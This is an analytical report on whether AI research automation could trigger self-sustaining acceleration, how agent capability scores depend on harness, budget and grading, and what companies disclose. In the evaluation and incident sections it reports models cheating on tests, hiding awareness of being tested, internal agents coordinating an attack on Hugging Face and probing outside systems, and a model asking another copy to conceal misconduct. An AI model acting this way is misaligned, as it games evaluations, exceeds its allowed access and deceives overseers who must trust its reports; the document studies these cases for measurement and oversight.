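How serious this is depends on whether more thinking can replace some of the experiments. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, research labour can largely replace computing power; if it is below 1, the scarcer of the two limits progress. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate it from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The later paper they worked on with Cunningham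 calls these findings inconclusive. One unresolved problem is whether experiments have to grow as models do. If researchers can learn little about large models from small experiments, each useful test will need more computing power over time.

The benefits of better algorithms may also depend on having more computing power. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that algorithmic progress in pretraining ran at 2.5 times a year for frontier-sized models but only 1.5 times for small ones. If this pattern were extreme, a company with a fixed stock of chips would reach a point where better algorithms no longer improved its models. The pattern may instead reflect which algorithms companies looked for, which would make it less of an obstacle to fast progress. Companies were building ever larger models, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that suit large models and little reason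 to look for others.

Diminishing returns are already part of r, but a single average hides the differences between kinds of research. Suppose training involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process free, the total cost falls only by half. Some processes also have little room for improvement. If the programs that run calculations on a chip already reach 50 per cent of its capacity, they can become at most twice as efficient. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises algorithms to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, the harvest speeds up at first and then returns to the speed of the people on the ladders.

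Data could be another limit. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most apparent algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Filtering bad text out of pretraining data seems to give a one-time gain, but AI systems may be able to help build the tasks that developers use in reinforcement learning, and those tasks could keep improving. Training time is also a limit, because a company whose AI systems have a new idea still has to wait for the next training run to finish before it has a better model.

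The simple model is too pessimistic in one respect, because it holds the number of chips fixed. Better AI models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, which help make better models. Cunningham and colleagues think this is already happening at individual companies. They expect it to work more slowly than improvements in software, and shortages of electricity or money could limit it.

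### Estimates of the return to research

If progress is steady, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) found that software efficiency had grown faster than research effort, which puts r above 1. They concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates the research.

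Cunningham and colleagues use r = 1, the border between acceleration and slowdown. They take software efficiency to triple each year and assume research effort does too, because company staff have grown by a factor of two to three a year and the world's stock of AI chips by a factor of about 3.3. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of effort gives ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1.

Other estimates of software progress would raise or lower r substantially. Those that Cunningham and colleagues list range from a factor of 1.5 a year, for pretraining small models, to a factor of ten a year, for everything that goes into a model. If research effort triples annually, these imply r values of about 0.4 and 2.1. Part of the range comes from differences in what the studies measure, but it includes both of the worked cases above, one in which progress explodes and one in which it slows down.

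The figures for research effort are weak too. A company's headcount includes salespeople and lawyers. Outsiders don't know how companies divide their research spending, and estimates of the computing power behind individual models have been uncertain since 2024. The calculation also assumes steady growth, but growth would no longer be steady once AI started to change the pace.

More fundamentally, staff and computing power grew together, so past data can't show how much progress came from each. An r measured while companies were buying three times as many chips every year may be too high for a world where only the AI workforce grows. Ho and Whitfill therefore want experiments. A company could randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress, though this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more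 they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both, which would be much cheaper.

### A step up in speed or a speed that keeps rising

A company's progress can speed up without starting an intelligence explosion. A new coding agent might double the pace of research once, and the pace would then stay at that level. In a self-sustaining acceleration, each improvement makes the next one come faster.

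The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model, is a convenient scale for distinguishing different kinds of acceleration. Multiplying computing power by ten adds about 15 points, so steady exponential progress appears as a straight line. If progress speeds up once, the line becomes steeper and then continues straight. If progress keeps speeding up, the line keeps getting steeper. During a temporary growth spurt, the line steepens for a while and then flattens back towards its old slope.

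The growth model predicts that a single boost to research effort speeds up progress only temporarily. Suppose a company's research effort triples every year, and then a new tool doubles it. Software improves twice as fast at first, but after a year it improves only 20 per cent faster than before the tool arrived, because the company has used up discoveries it would otherwise have made later. If the pace stays doubled for longer, that suggests something keeps adding to research effort. It could be better AI, but it could equally be more chips or more people, which would look the same on the chart.

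It takes at least five scores, even perfectly accurate ones, to distinguish a one-time increase in pace from a continuing acceleration. Three scores give two slopes, which are enough to show that the pace changed. Four scores give three slopes, but each could be steeper than the last even after a single increase, if it happened during the middle interval. A fifth score adds a fourth slope, and if that is steeper still, a single increase can't explain the pattern.

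Real scores contain errors, so detecting acceleration takes longer. For example, a company might score a new model every three months, with each score typically off by two points. If progress had already reached 30 points a year and that pace kept rising by 15 points a year each year, the company would need about seven scores, covering 18 months, to distinguish the curve from a straight line with ordinary statistical confidence. In the r = 2 case, software would double almost three more times in those 18 months. Scoring training checkpoints as well as finished models would help, as would measuring the parts of the loop directly.

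An acceleration could also be confined to certain skills. AI may improve very quickly at work that a computer can check, such as mathematics and optimising code, and much more slowly at work with no clear right answer. The loop needs only the skills that improve algorithms, so an index made mostly of coding and mathematics problems could rise sharply while AI's usefulness in a hospital or a law firm improved at the old rate.

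### The dispute over whether the loop sustains itself

Some observers take AI's growing role in research as evidence that full automation is on the way, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools, according to a workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether acceleration would be self-sustaining. They multiplied r by the capability gained from better software and by the research effort gained from better capability. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the product is more than 1. If r = 1 and the historical relation between computing power and ECI scores holds, each additional ECI point has to raise research effort by at least 15 per cent for acceleration to sustain itself.

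To estimate the real figure, they compare two Claude models that are 16 points apart, 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and the later Opus 4.8. They assume that AI gave engineers no speed-up at the start of the period, and for the end they use the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey. This works out at a compounded speed-up of about 9 per cent per point, so they conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain themselves, though the loops appear to be getting stronger.

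The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say, and speeding up engineers speeds up research by less, because research also needs computing power. Both considerations support their conclusion. But 9 per cent is an average over more than a year. If the whole gain had come during the last eight points, each would have added 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. The threshold also depends on r. If software improves tenfold a year, the highest estimate, the threshold drops to about 7 per cent, and 9 per cent would exceed it. In a METR note with the same title as the paper, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

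Ramez Naam, a technologist and author, was more sceptical in an essay the same month, *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* On his reading, OpenAI's models had made no clear progress on the company's real research tasks. How much research a better model adds is the most uncertain part of the calculation. A model can gain many points on public benchmarks without becoming a better researcher, and then the loop gets no stronger. METR's finding in November that Anthropic's pace had doubled in a year is evidence that something has changed, but the doubling could still turn out to be a one-time gain or a temporary burst.

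On 28 September, more than 20 researchers published a paper on what might happen if AI R&D became automated. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, all writing in a personal capacity, according to Stan (2026) in *The window for action may close*. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI today. Many copies of an AI system can run at once, so automation could add the equivalent of millions more people, according to the summary in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* Hinton and his co-authors think preliminary evidence suggests that this increase could overcome diminishing returns and hard-to-automate tasks. In one of their scenarios, a year's worth of advances takes weeks. They also say that an intelligence explosion is far from certain, and that limited computing power,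 diminishing returns and slow training runs are among the things that could prevent it, according to Olson (2026) in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop is while people still do much of the research, and Hinton and his co-authors ask what happens once people no longer do much of it. The loop could be weak today and strong later, because a better model should add more research as AI takes over more of the work.

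Another formula from Cunningham and colleagues gives an idea of how far that would have to go. It multiplies the share of research spending that pays for running AI researchers by the value of extra capability relative to running extra copies. Estimates of that relative value from older data range from 0.15 to 0.3. At 0.3, the loop would sustain itself once AI researchers took up about half of all research spending, while at 0.15 it would fall just short even if they took up the whole budget. Nobody outside the companies knows the current share. It is probably still low, but OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

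Forecasts don't settle the dispute. In August 2025, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reported a pilot study in which the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective computing power (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, gave 8 per cent. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system could autonomously build its successor by the end of 2028. That is a different question, since an AI system could build its successor autonomously but no faster than people would.

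### What an observer would have to track

Cunningham and colleagues end up with a wish list of data that companies could publish, and GovAI's summary asks for reporting on several of the same things. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose further measures and warn that none is reliable alone. Someone trying to tell whether the loop is sustaining itself would need:

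- Capability scores for each company's best internal models, every few months and with their margins of error. The tests should include work that computers can't easily check.
- The computing power needed to reach a fixed level of capability, measured each year and for models of several sizes. This shows how fast software is improving, and whether the improvement depends on building larger models.
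- The computing power used to train each new model, so that observers can separate the effect of better software from that of more chips.
- Total research spending, divided into staff, experiments, data and the running of AI researchers, with the growth of each. Combined with the pace of software progress, this gives an estimate of r. The share spent on AI researchers also shows how close the company is to the thresholds above.
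- How much research a better model adds. The best evidence would come from trials that randomly assign staff to a newer or an older model.
- The share of technical advances that AI systems make largely on their own, and how researchers spend their time. If people spend more and more of it on one kind of task, that task is probably the bottleneck.
- How often AI systems make important research decisions, such as what to try next, since an AI system that only carries out people's ideas still leaves them setting the pace.

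## Why AI agents make capability hard to state

A company could publish scores for its best unreleased models every few months and still leave outsiders unsure what those models can do. When a chatbot answers an exam question, the result depends mostly on the model. An agent works through many steps, so its result also depends on the software around it, the computing power it is given and how testers grade the outcome. Changing any of these can affect the score as much as switching to a newer model.

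### The harness

Engineers call the software around an agent its harness. It supplies the model with tools, instructions and memory.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and people can solve all of the games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent under one harness and 99.9 per cent under another. ARC Prize published both figures on the same day in September 2026.

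The first, the Standard harness, is a minimal interface that works the same way for every company's models. As a game goes on, the model can rely only on notes it has chosen to keep. The second, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can build on earlier work.

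The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings, which control how much the model thinks before it acts. A fair comparison uses the same setting for both:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did far better in OpenAI's harness with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at full effort. The run at the maximum setting was also cheaper with the Provider Adapter, costing about $17,000 compared with $26,000 with the Standard harness.

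Both scores are correct. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies or tracking progress over time, as long as the harness stays the same. The Provider Adapter is a better guide to what a company's own staff, who have the company's tools, can get out of an internal model.

Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored under the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's launch coverage did this too. When both models used the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent. That is still a very large improvement, but some of the remaining gain was available before Astra came out. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported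 that retaining Sol's reasoning and condensing its conversations tripled its scores.

A more elaborate harness doesn't always make a model more accurate. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* mentions a test on another set of unsolved mathematical conjectures, where giving models such a harness and an offline library of papers made no difference to accuracy. Testers therefore have to measure the effect for each benchmark.

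### The budget

Adamczewski and Bloom's own benchmark shows how much a result can depend on money. It contains 68 conjectures posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each one in Lean, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra solved two of the 68 and four other models solved none.

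Epoch AI then made further attempts with larger budgets and various setups, and Astra solved three more problems, bringing the total to five. The successful runs on those three cost between $363 and $1,384 each, so the $300 limit would have stopped all of them. Larger budgets didn't help with most problems, however. All 172 of Epoch AI's attempts on other problems in the set failed.

The cheapest successful runs on the five problems cost less than $1,600 in total, while all the attempts cost over $220,000. Someone who heard only about the successes could conclude that Astra settles important conjectures for a few hundred dollars each. Adamczewski and Bloom call solutions announced without the failures "a numerator without a denominator". Companies have often presented unreleased models this way. On 1 August, before Astra's release, OpenAI announced that the model had made ten mathematical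 advances, as Quanta Magazine reported. Epoch AI complains that companies have disclosed little about the experiments behind such results.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. The unreleased model behind OpenAI's October manuscripts solved many of them. Astra's score of 3 per cent was an accurate but narrow measure, and it gave little indication of what a stronger internal model, with an unknown budget, would do within two months.

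A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated time horizons on cybersecurity tasks at an 80 per cent success rate. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million per task increased the estimated horizon of the best models from about two hours to about 14.

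A low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that would take a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week's work. One of its simulated network attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model AISI tested could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

The budget also changes how fast AI seems to be improving. Newer models make better use of extra tokens, so the trend for models released over the past year was about 60 per cent steeper with the larger budget. If a company raised its testing budget from one model to the next, its scores would accelerate partly because of the budget, but it could miss a real acceleration if it kept the budget low.

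A larger token budget helps more on some benchmarks than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), AISI researchers ran six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens added about 12 percentage points on difficult mathematics problems. On HealthBench, a test of medical reasoning, raising it from 16,000 to ten million added only 0.3 points.

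Scores also depended on feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, letting models submit repeated answers added 25 points if testers told them whether each answer was right, but only nine if they didn't. Someone using a model on an unsolved research problem usually can't tell it whether its answer is right.

### How testers count cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and got three very different time horizons from the same runs. METR times skilled people on each task, then fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

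Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same kind of harness. It exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task had ruled out. METR could treat these attempts in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
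| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Counting cheating as failure can understate what a model can do, because the model might have completed the task honestly if the shortcut hadn't been there. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding these attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for a strong model. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

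METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. But the trend is weak evidence when the question is whether progress has suddenly sped up.

Grading can mislead even when nobody cheats. Many coding benchmarks accept a solution if it passes automated tests. In March, METR's *Notes* reported that the software's maintainers would reject roughly half of the solutions from recent agents that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark.

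### Too few long tasks

Time horizons are popular because they express capability in units that anyone can understand, but they are easy to misread. A horizon of 11 hours means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks of a certain kind that take a skilled person 11 hours, not that it can work unsupervised for that long. Someone who needs a task done reliably would have to use the horizon for a higher success rate, which is shorter.

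The tests also have too few long tasks to measure the strongest models precisely. In January, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. That sample is still so small that a model with a true success rate of 50 per cent on such tasks could easily score anywhere between about a third and two-thirds.

When a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, its curve doesn't fall to 50 per cent within the range the tasks cover, so the estimate depends on how far testers are willing to extend the curve beyond their data. A few successes or failures can then change the estimate from tens of hours to thousands.

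Adding longer tasks is slow and expensive. A skilled person has to complete each one, or at least estimate its length, and by AISI's figures, an agent may use billions of tokens on each attempt at a week-long task. The existing tasks are worst at measuring the unreleased models that might reveal an acceleration. Saying that a model's horizon exceeds the longest reliable measurement is more honest than giving a precise figure, but outsiders can't calculate a rate of progress from two such statements.

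### Awareness of being tested

A model that can tell a test from real work may behave differently in each. In November, METR's Uzay Girit and colleagues used AI agents to explore 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. They found that recent models can increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because a test environment looks fake or a task looks like a trap.

How this awareness distorts a score depends on the test. In tests of dangerous capabilities, a model that refuses to take part looks weaker than it is. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an account of an experiment in which METR planted fake labels in some of GPT-5's tasks. The model was more likely to refuse when a label indicated a test of dangerous cyber capabilities, and it rarely mentioned the label in its final output. In tests of alignment, awareness is more likely to make a model look better behaved than it is.

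*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model so often remarked that it was in a test. Testers can at least see such remarks, but the forum post *Where we are on evaluation awareness* cites Mythos as a model that behaved as though it recognised a test without showing any sign of this in its written reasoning.

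Developers may produce this awareness without meaning to. OpenAI found that, in o3 and later models, reasoning about grading and oversight increased during reinforcement learning meant to improve capabilities. The increase also appeared in capability tests and games, so capability tests are at risk as well as alignment tests.

Two tests of Astra show how hard it can be to interpret a reassuring result. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it is allowed to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. But on 28 September, AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web reported rates of 29.2 per cent of runs for Astra and 6.3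 per cent for Sol.

The two tests ranked the models in opposite order. Astra may have recognised only one of them as a test, but the tests also used different tasks, and nobody has shown which difference caused the reversal. OpenAI's 0 per cent is therefore evidence about one kind of situation and doesn't establish that Astra generally stays within its limits.

### Which system a disclosure describes

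Inside a company, both the conditions and the model itself change. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a company has to keep a model it sells fairly stable for its customers, but has no such reason to keep an internal system stable. Staff can keep training the internal system on the company's own code, connect it to new tools or split it into several versions for different jobs.

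Even models with the same name can differ. Anthropic gave AISI two checkpoints of Mythos Preview at different times. McFadyen and colleagues note that the later one was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks from start to finish. A report that named only "Mythos Preview" would omit this difference. Apollo Research also received two checkpoints of Opus 4.6, only two days apart, according to the system card that Ivanov quotes.

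Capability is even harder to state when agents work together. One model may divide a project among copies of itself or call on other models, and the group may do things that none of its members would do alone. Kwon and Casper argue that this makes it hard even to decide what counts as part of "the system". A score for one agent with a terminal is weak evidence of what a thousand agents could do if they can exchange messages and start training runs.

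A company also has to decide when an old model becomes a new one. It could count each pretraining run as a new model, but then reinforcement learning could greatly improve a model without making it new. If it counted every change to the parameters, it would have to report new models daily. If it went by product names, it would leave out any internal version that never gets one.

New laws in California and New York let large developers decide when a model has changed enough to require disclosure, but developers must publish the criteria they use. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that its developer assesses in January and then adjusts every day. By March it may be much more capable, although no single adjustment seemed important enough to report.

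Suppose a company promised to report any update that raised a model's ECI score by at least five points. Ten updates of two points each would add 20 points without triggering a report. At the historical rate, a model gains that much from about 20 times more computing power. The company could close this gap by comparing each version with the last one it disclosed instead of the one just before it. It would also have to count new tools and larger budgets as changes, since these can add capability even when the model's parameters stay the same.

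### Harm outside the company before release

Internal agents can affect people outside a company before anyone has established what the agents can do. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face made it public on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. A rule requiring companies to report incidents promptly can't help until the companies notice the incidents.

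In an independent investigation published on 26 August, METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the main aim seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers. The scale matters for capability statements because a test of one agent could not have shown what several hundred would do together.

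In another incident, an internal agent gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, along with a framework for reporting them. Its disclosures that month included agents that had probed US government websites, according to the Associated Press.

A reporting framework gives outsiders information that benchmarks can't, because it covers what agents did in real use as well as in tests. But incident counts are hard to interpret, because a company that watches its agents closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't. To make sense of a total, readers also need to know how much work the agents did and how serious an event had to be for the company to count it.

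A fall in detected misbehaviour may not be good news. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it was somewhat reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught misbehaviour inside the company and that OpenAI had shared those cases. In one case, a model tried to get another copy to conceal evidence of misconduct. If future models showed much less misbehaviour, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that only deep access to a company's internal systems could show whether models are behaving better or have become better at hiding misbehaviour.

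### What a capability statement has to specify

The official run of the Erdős benchmark comes close to a usable statement about an agent:

| What readers need to know | Astra on the Erdős problems |
|---|---|
| Version of the model | A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra |
| Harness and tools | A published harness with a terminal, a text editor, memory, helper agents and an offline library, but no internet |
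| Budget | $300 and 72 hours of working time per problem |
| Attempts | One per problem, with every failure counted |
| Human help | None |
| Definition of success | A Lean proof or disproof that passes an independent checker |
| Result | 2 of 68, or 3 per cent, with a standard error of about 2 points |

A company reporting on an internal model should identify the exact checkpoint, since "pre-release version" could describe many. It should also state the reasoning setting, whether the model's safeguards were on, and how many copies worked together. If staff normally use a better harness or a larger budget than the testers did, the test result describes a weaker system than the one the company uses. The company should then report a second result under its staff's usual conditions, and ideally a curve showing how the score rises with spending.

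For other benchmarks, the company would have to explain how it treated cheating and, if the choice of rule affects the result meaningfully, give the result under each reasonable rule. A time horizon should come with its success rate, its margin of error and the number of tasks near that length. Testers should also report how often the model recognised the test, and whether its behaviour changed when they made the test more realistic or altered the test's labels.

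Readers also need to know who ran the test and who could stop its publication. METR's evaluation of Sol required OpenAI's review and approval. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block any that relied on non-public information. METR therefore advises the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

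## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

In October 2026, some Anthropic employees said in informal Slack polls that the company's latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. At that time, the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as a year earlier, on its own capabilities index. Both figures could be right, because an employee may write code 12 times faster without doing research 12 times faster, and faster researchers still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

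### Speeding up part of the work

Suppose AI can help with a share f of the work, measured by how long the work took before AI, and makes that part s times faster. If everything else takes as long as before, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If a project used to take 100 hours and AI now does 55 hours of that work 12 times faster, those 55 hours shrink to about 4.6. The other 45 hours don't change, so the project takes just under 50 hours and the overall pace only roughly doubles. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 45 hours, which limits the overall speedup to about 2.2 times.

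Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that don't get faster limit how much the whole can speed up. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how this happened with code review at Anthropic, where Claude produced more code and the people checking it became the bottleneck. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues warn that a hundredfold gain on some parts of research might barely change the overall pace. They had Claude Opus 4.8 agents work on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both results.

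It is easy to put the wrong share of time into the formula. In the example, the work that AI speeds up takes only 9 per cent of the project's time after the twelvefold gain. If staff instead reported that it took 55 per cent of their time after the gain, the overall speed-up would be about sevenfold.

The formula also assumes that people keep doing the same tasks in the same proportions. When code takes less effort to write, researchers may write more of it and find ways to make it useful, in which case the formula understates their gain.

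### Code written by AI

AI companies often publish the share of their code that AI writes. In May 2026, Anthropic put Claude's share of the code merged into its shared codebase at over 80 per cent, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Chan and colleagues cite a figure of 50 per cent for new code at Google.

This share alone isn't enough to calculate a speed-up. If Anthropic's staff still wrote as much code as before and Claude added four times that amount, the company would have five times as much code. But the total would stay the same if Claude only wrote code that staff would otherwise have written.

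Anthropic also reported that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a July note, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate how much more research this represents, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. He assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI and that AI helps only with coding. In his simplest model, each doubling of code raises a researcher's output by about 41 per cent, so an eightfold increase, which is three doublings, multiplies output by 2.83.

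Anthropic's contributors wrote eight times as much code, which is more than the partial speed-up formula allows. If half the work is coding and a given amount of research always needs the same amount of code, instant coding could at most double a researcher's output, and the amount of code would double with it. The contributors must therefore have written more code for the same amount of research, so the dispute is about how much the extra code is worth.

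Kwa gives three reasons why the extra code might be worth little. First, AI may use more lines to do the same job. In an early METR trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If the true factor at Anthropic were 1.83, the middle estimate, an eightfold rise in code would be equivalent to a 4.4-fold rise, and the gain per researcher would be about twofold. Second, staff may have AI write things they would never have written by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. Third, people may spend more time on code than the research justifies because working with AI is fun. After weighing these, he estimates a gain of roughly 2.5-fold per researcher.

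Epoch AI has tried to measure effort instead of lines of code by having language models estimate how long engineers would have needed to write the same code without AI. Epoch treats the result as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something else.

When individual researchers get faster, the company's overall research speeds up by a smaller factor. Kwa uses a rough rule from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. With computing power fixed, making each researcher 2.5 times as productive raises the overall pace by a factor of about 1.7, and doubling the pace would require making each about 3.5 times as productive. This could explain why Anthropic said in April that AI's contribution was "well short of" doubling its rate of progress. But the exponents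 are a guess, and the result depends on them as much as on anything in the code data.

### Agent hours and OpenAI's research intern

Companies can also count the hours their agents work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Valued at the prices customers pay, agent use was more than $600 a day for the median researcher and more than $7,000 for the top tenth.

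In March, agents at Anthropic overtook staff in total hours worked, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, which covers a study the company published in October. By August, the agents employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees.

iXBT's *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) cautions that these hours are time spent on computation and tool use, which may or may not have produced anything useful. An agent that spends an hour on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that fixes a serious bug. The count could even fall as models improve, since a faster agent needs fewer hours for the same job. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reads OpenAI's 3.1 as the amount of work the company hands to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace.

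Anthropic's study also suggests that the need for human input and supervision limits the agents. They spent around 80 per cent of session time waiting for human input. Setting up, directing and supervising AI took up 22 per cent of interactive sessions in spring 2026, up from 10 per cent the previous autumn. On some teams, reading everything Claude produced in these sessions could have taken more than half the working week.

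OpenAI has a more ambitious measure, based on what its agents can do. On 6 September it announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", meaning an AI system that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether agents had completed the tasks that researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. However, someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI found that agents need more steering as tasks get more complex, so tasks lasting days probably need at least as much help. Needing this help is compatible with OpenAI's claim, because an intern works under direction. But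 the definition sets no minimum success rate and no limit on how much of a researcher's time the intern may take up.

The success rates also depend on which tasks researchers delegate. The rates understate progress if researchers give agents harder work as the models improve, and overstate it if researchers learn to avoid tasks that agents do badly. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and agents may do worse on those.

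Some of OpenAI's other evidence doesn't require anyone to judge success. Researchers posted fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical support. Several teams noticed fewer people coming to their office hours for help with experiments, and one stopped holding them. Agents seem to have removed a real obstacle, though nobody can calculate a speed-up from this. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI had much more computing power by then. High-level planning still made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote, which fits OpenAI's statement that people set its research priorities.

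### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

On 17 September Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs, and how independently. The scale comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). Economists often study automation with O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American occupations and the tasks they involve, but its description of a computer scientist's job is too vague to be much use here. Epoch AI therefore drew up its own list of more than sixty tasks at a frontier AI company, from choosing what to work on to communicating the findings, and rated each from 0 to 5:

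| Level | What AI does |
|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing |
| AL1 | Helps occasionally, for example by looking things up |
| AL2 (assists) | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person does most of the steering and reviews everything |
| AL3 (collaborates) | Does large parts of the task under close human direction |
| AL4 (leads) | Completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
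| AL5 (autonomous) | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. "Leading" here means carrying out a request, so Claude can lead a task without any say in whether it was worth doing.

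Anthropic compiled the index from internal work records, such as Slack messages, and used its own models to rate them. Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective", and distinguishing close direction from supervision takes a lot of judgement. A newer model might rate the same records differently, which would move the index even if the work hadn't changed. Anthropic could check for this by having people, or another company's model, rate a sample of the same records.

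The jump from under 1 to 26 per cent may also overstate how sudden the change was. If many tasks were near the top of AL3 in February, a modest improvement could have pushed them into AL4 together. The full distribution across the levels would show whether this happened. The result also depends on how one divides and weights the tasks, since a task that Claude leads could count twice if it were split in two.

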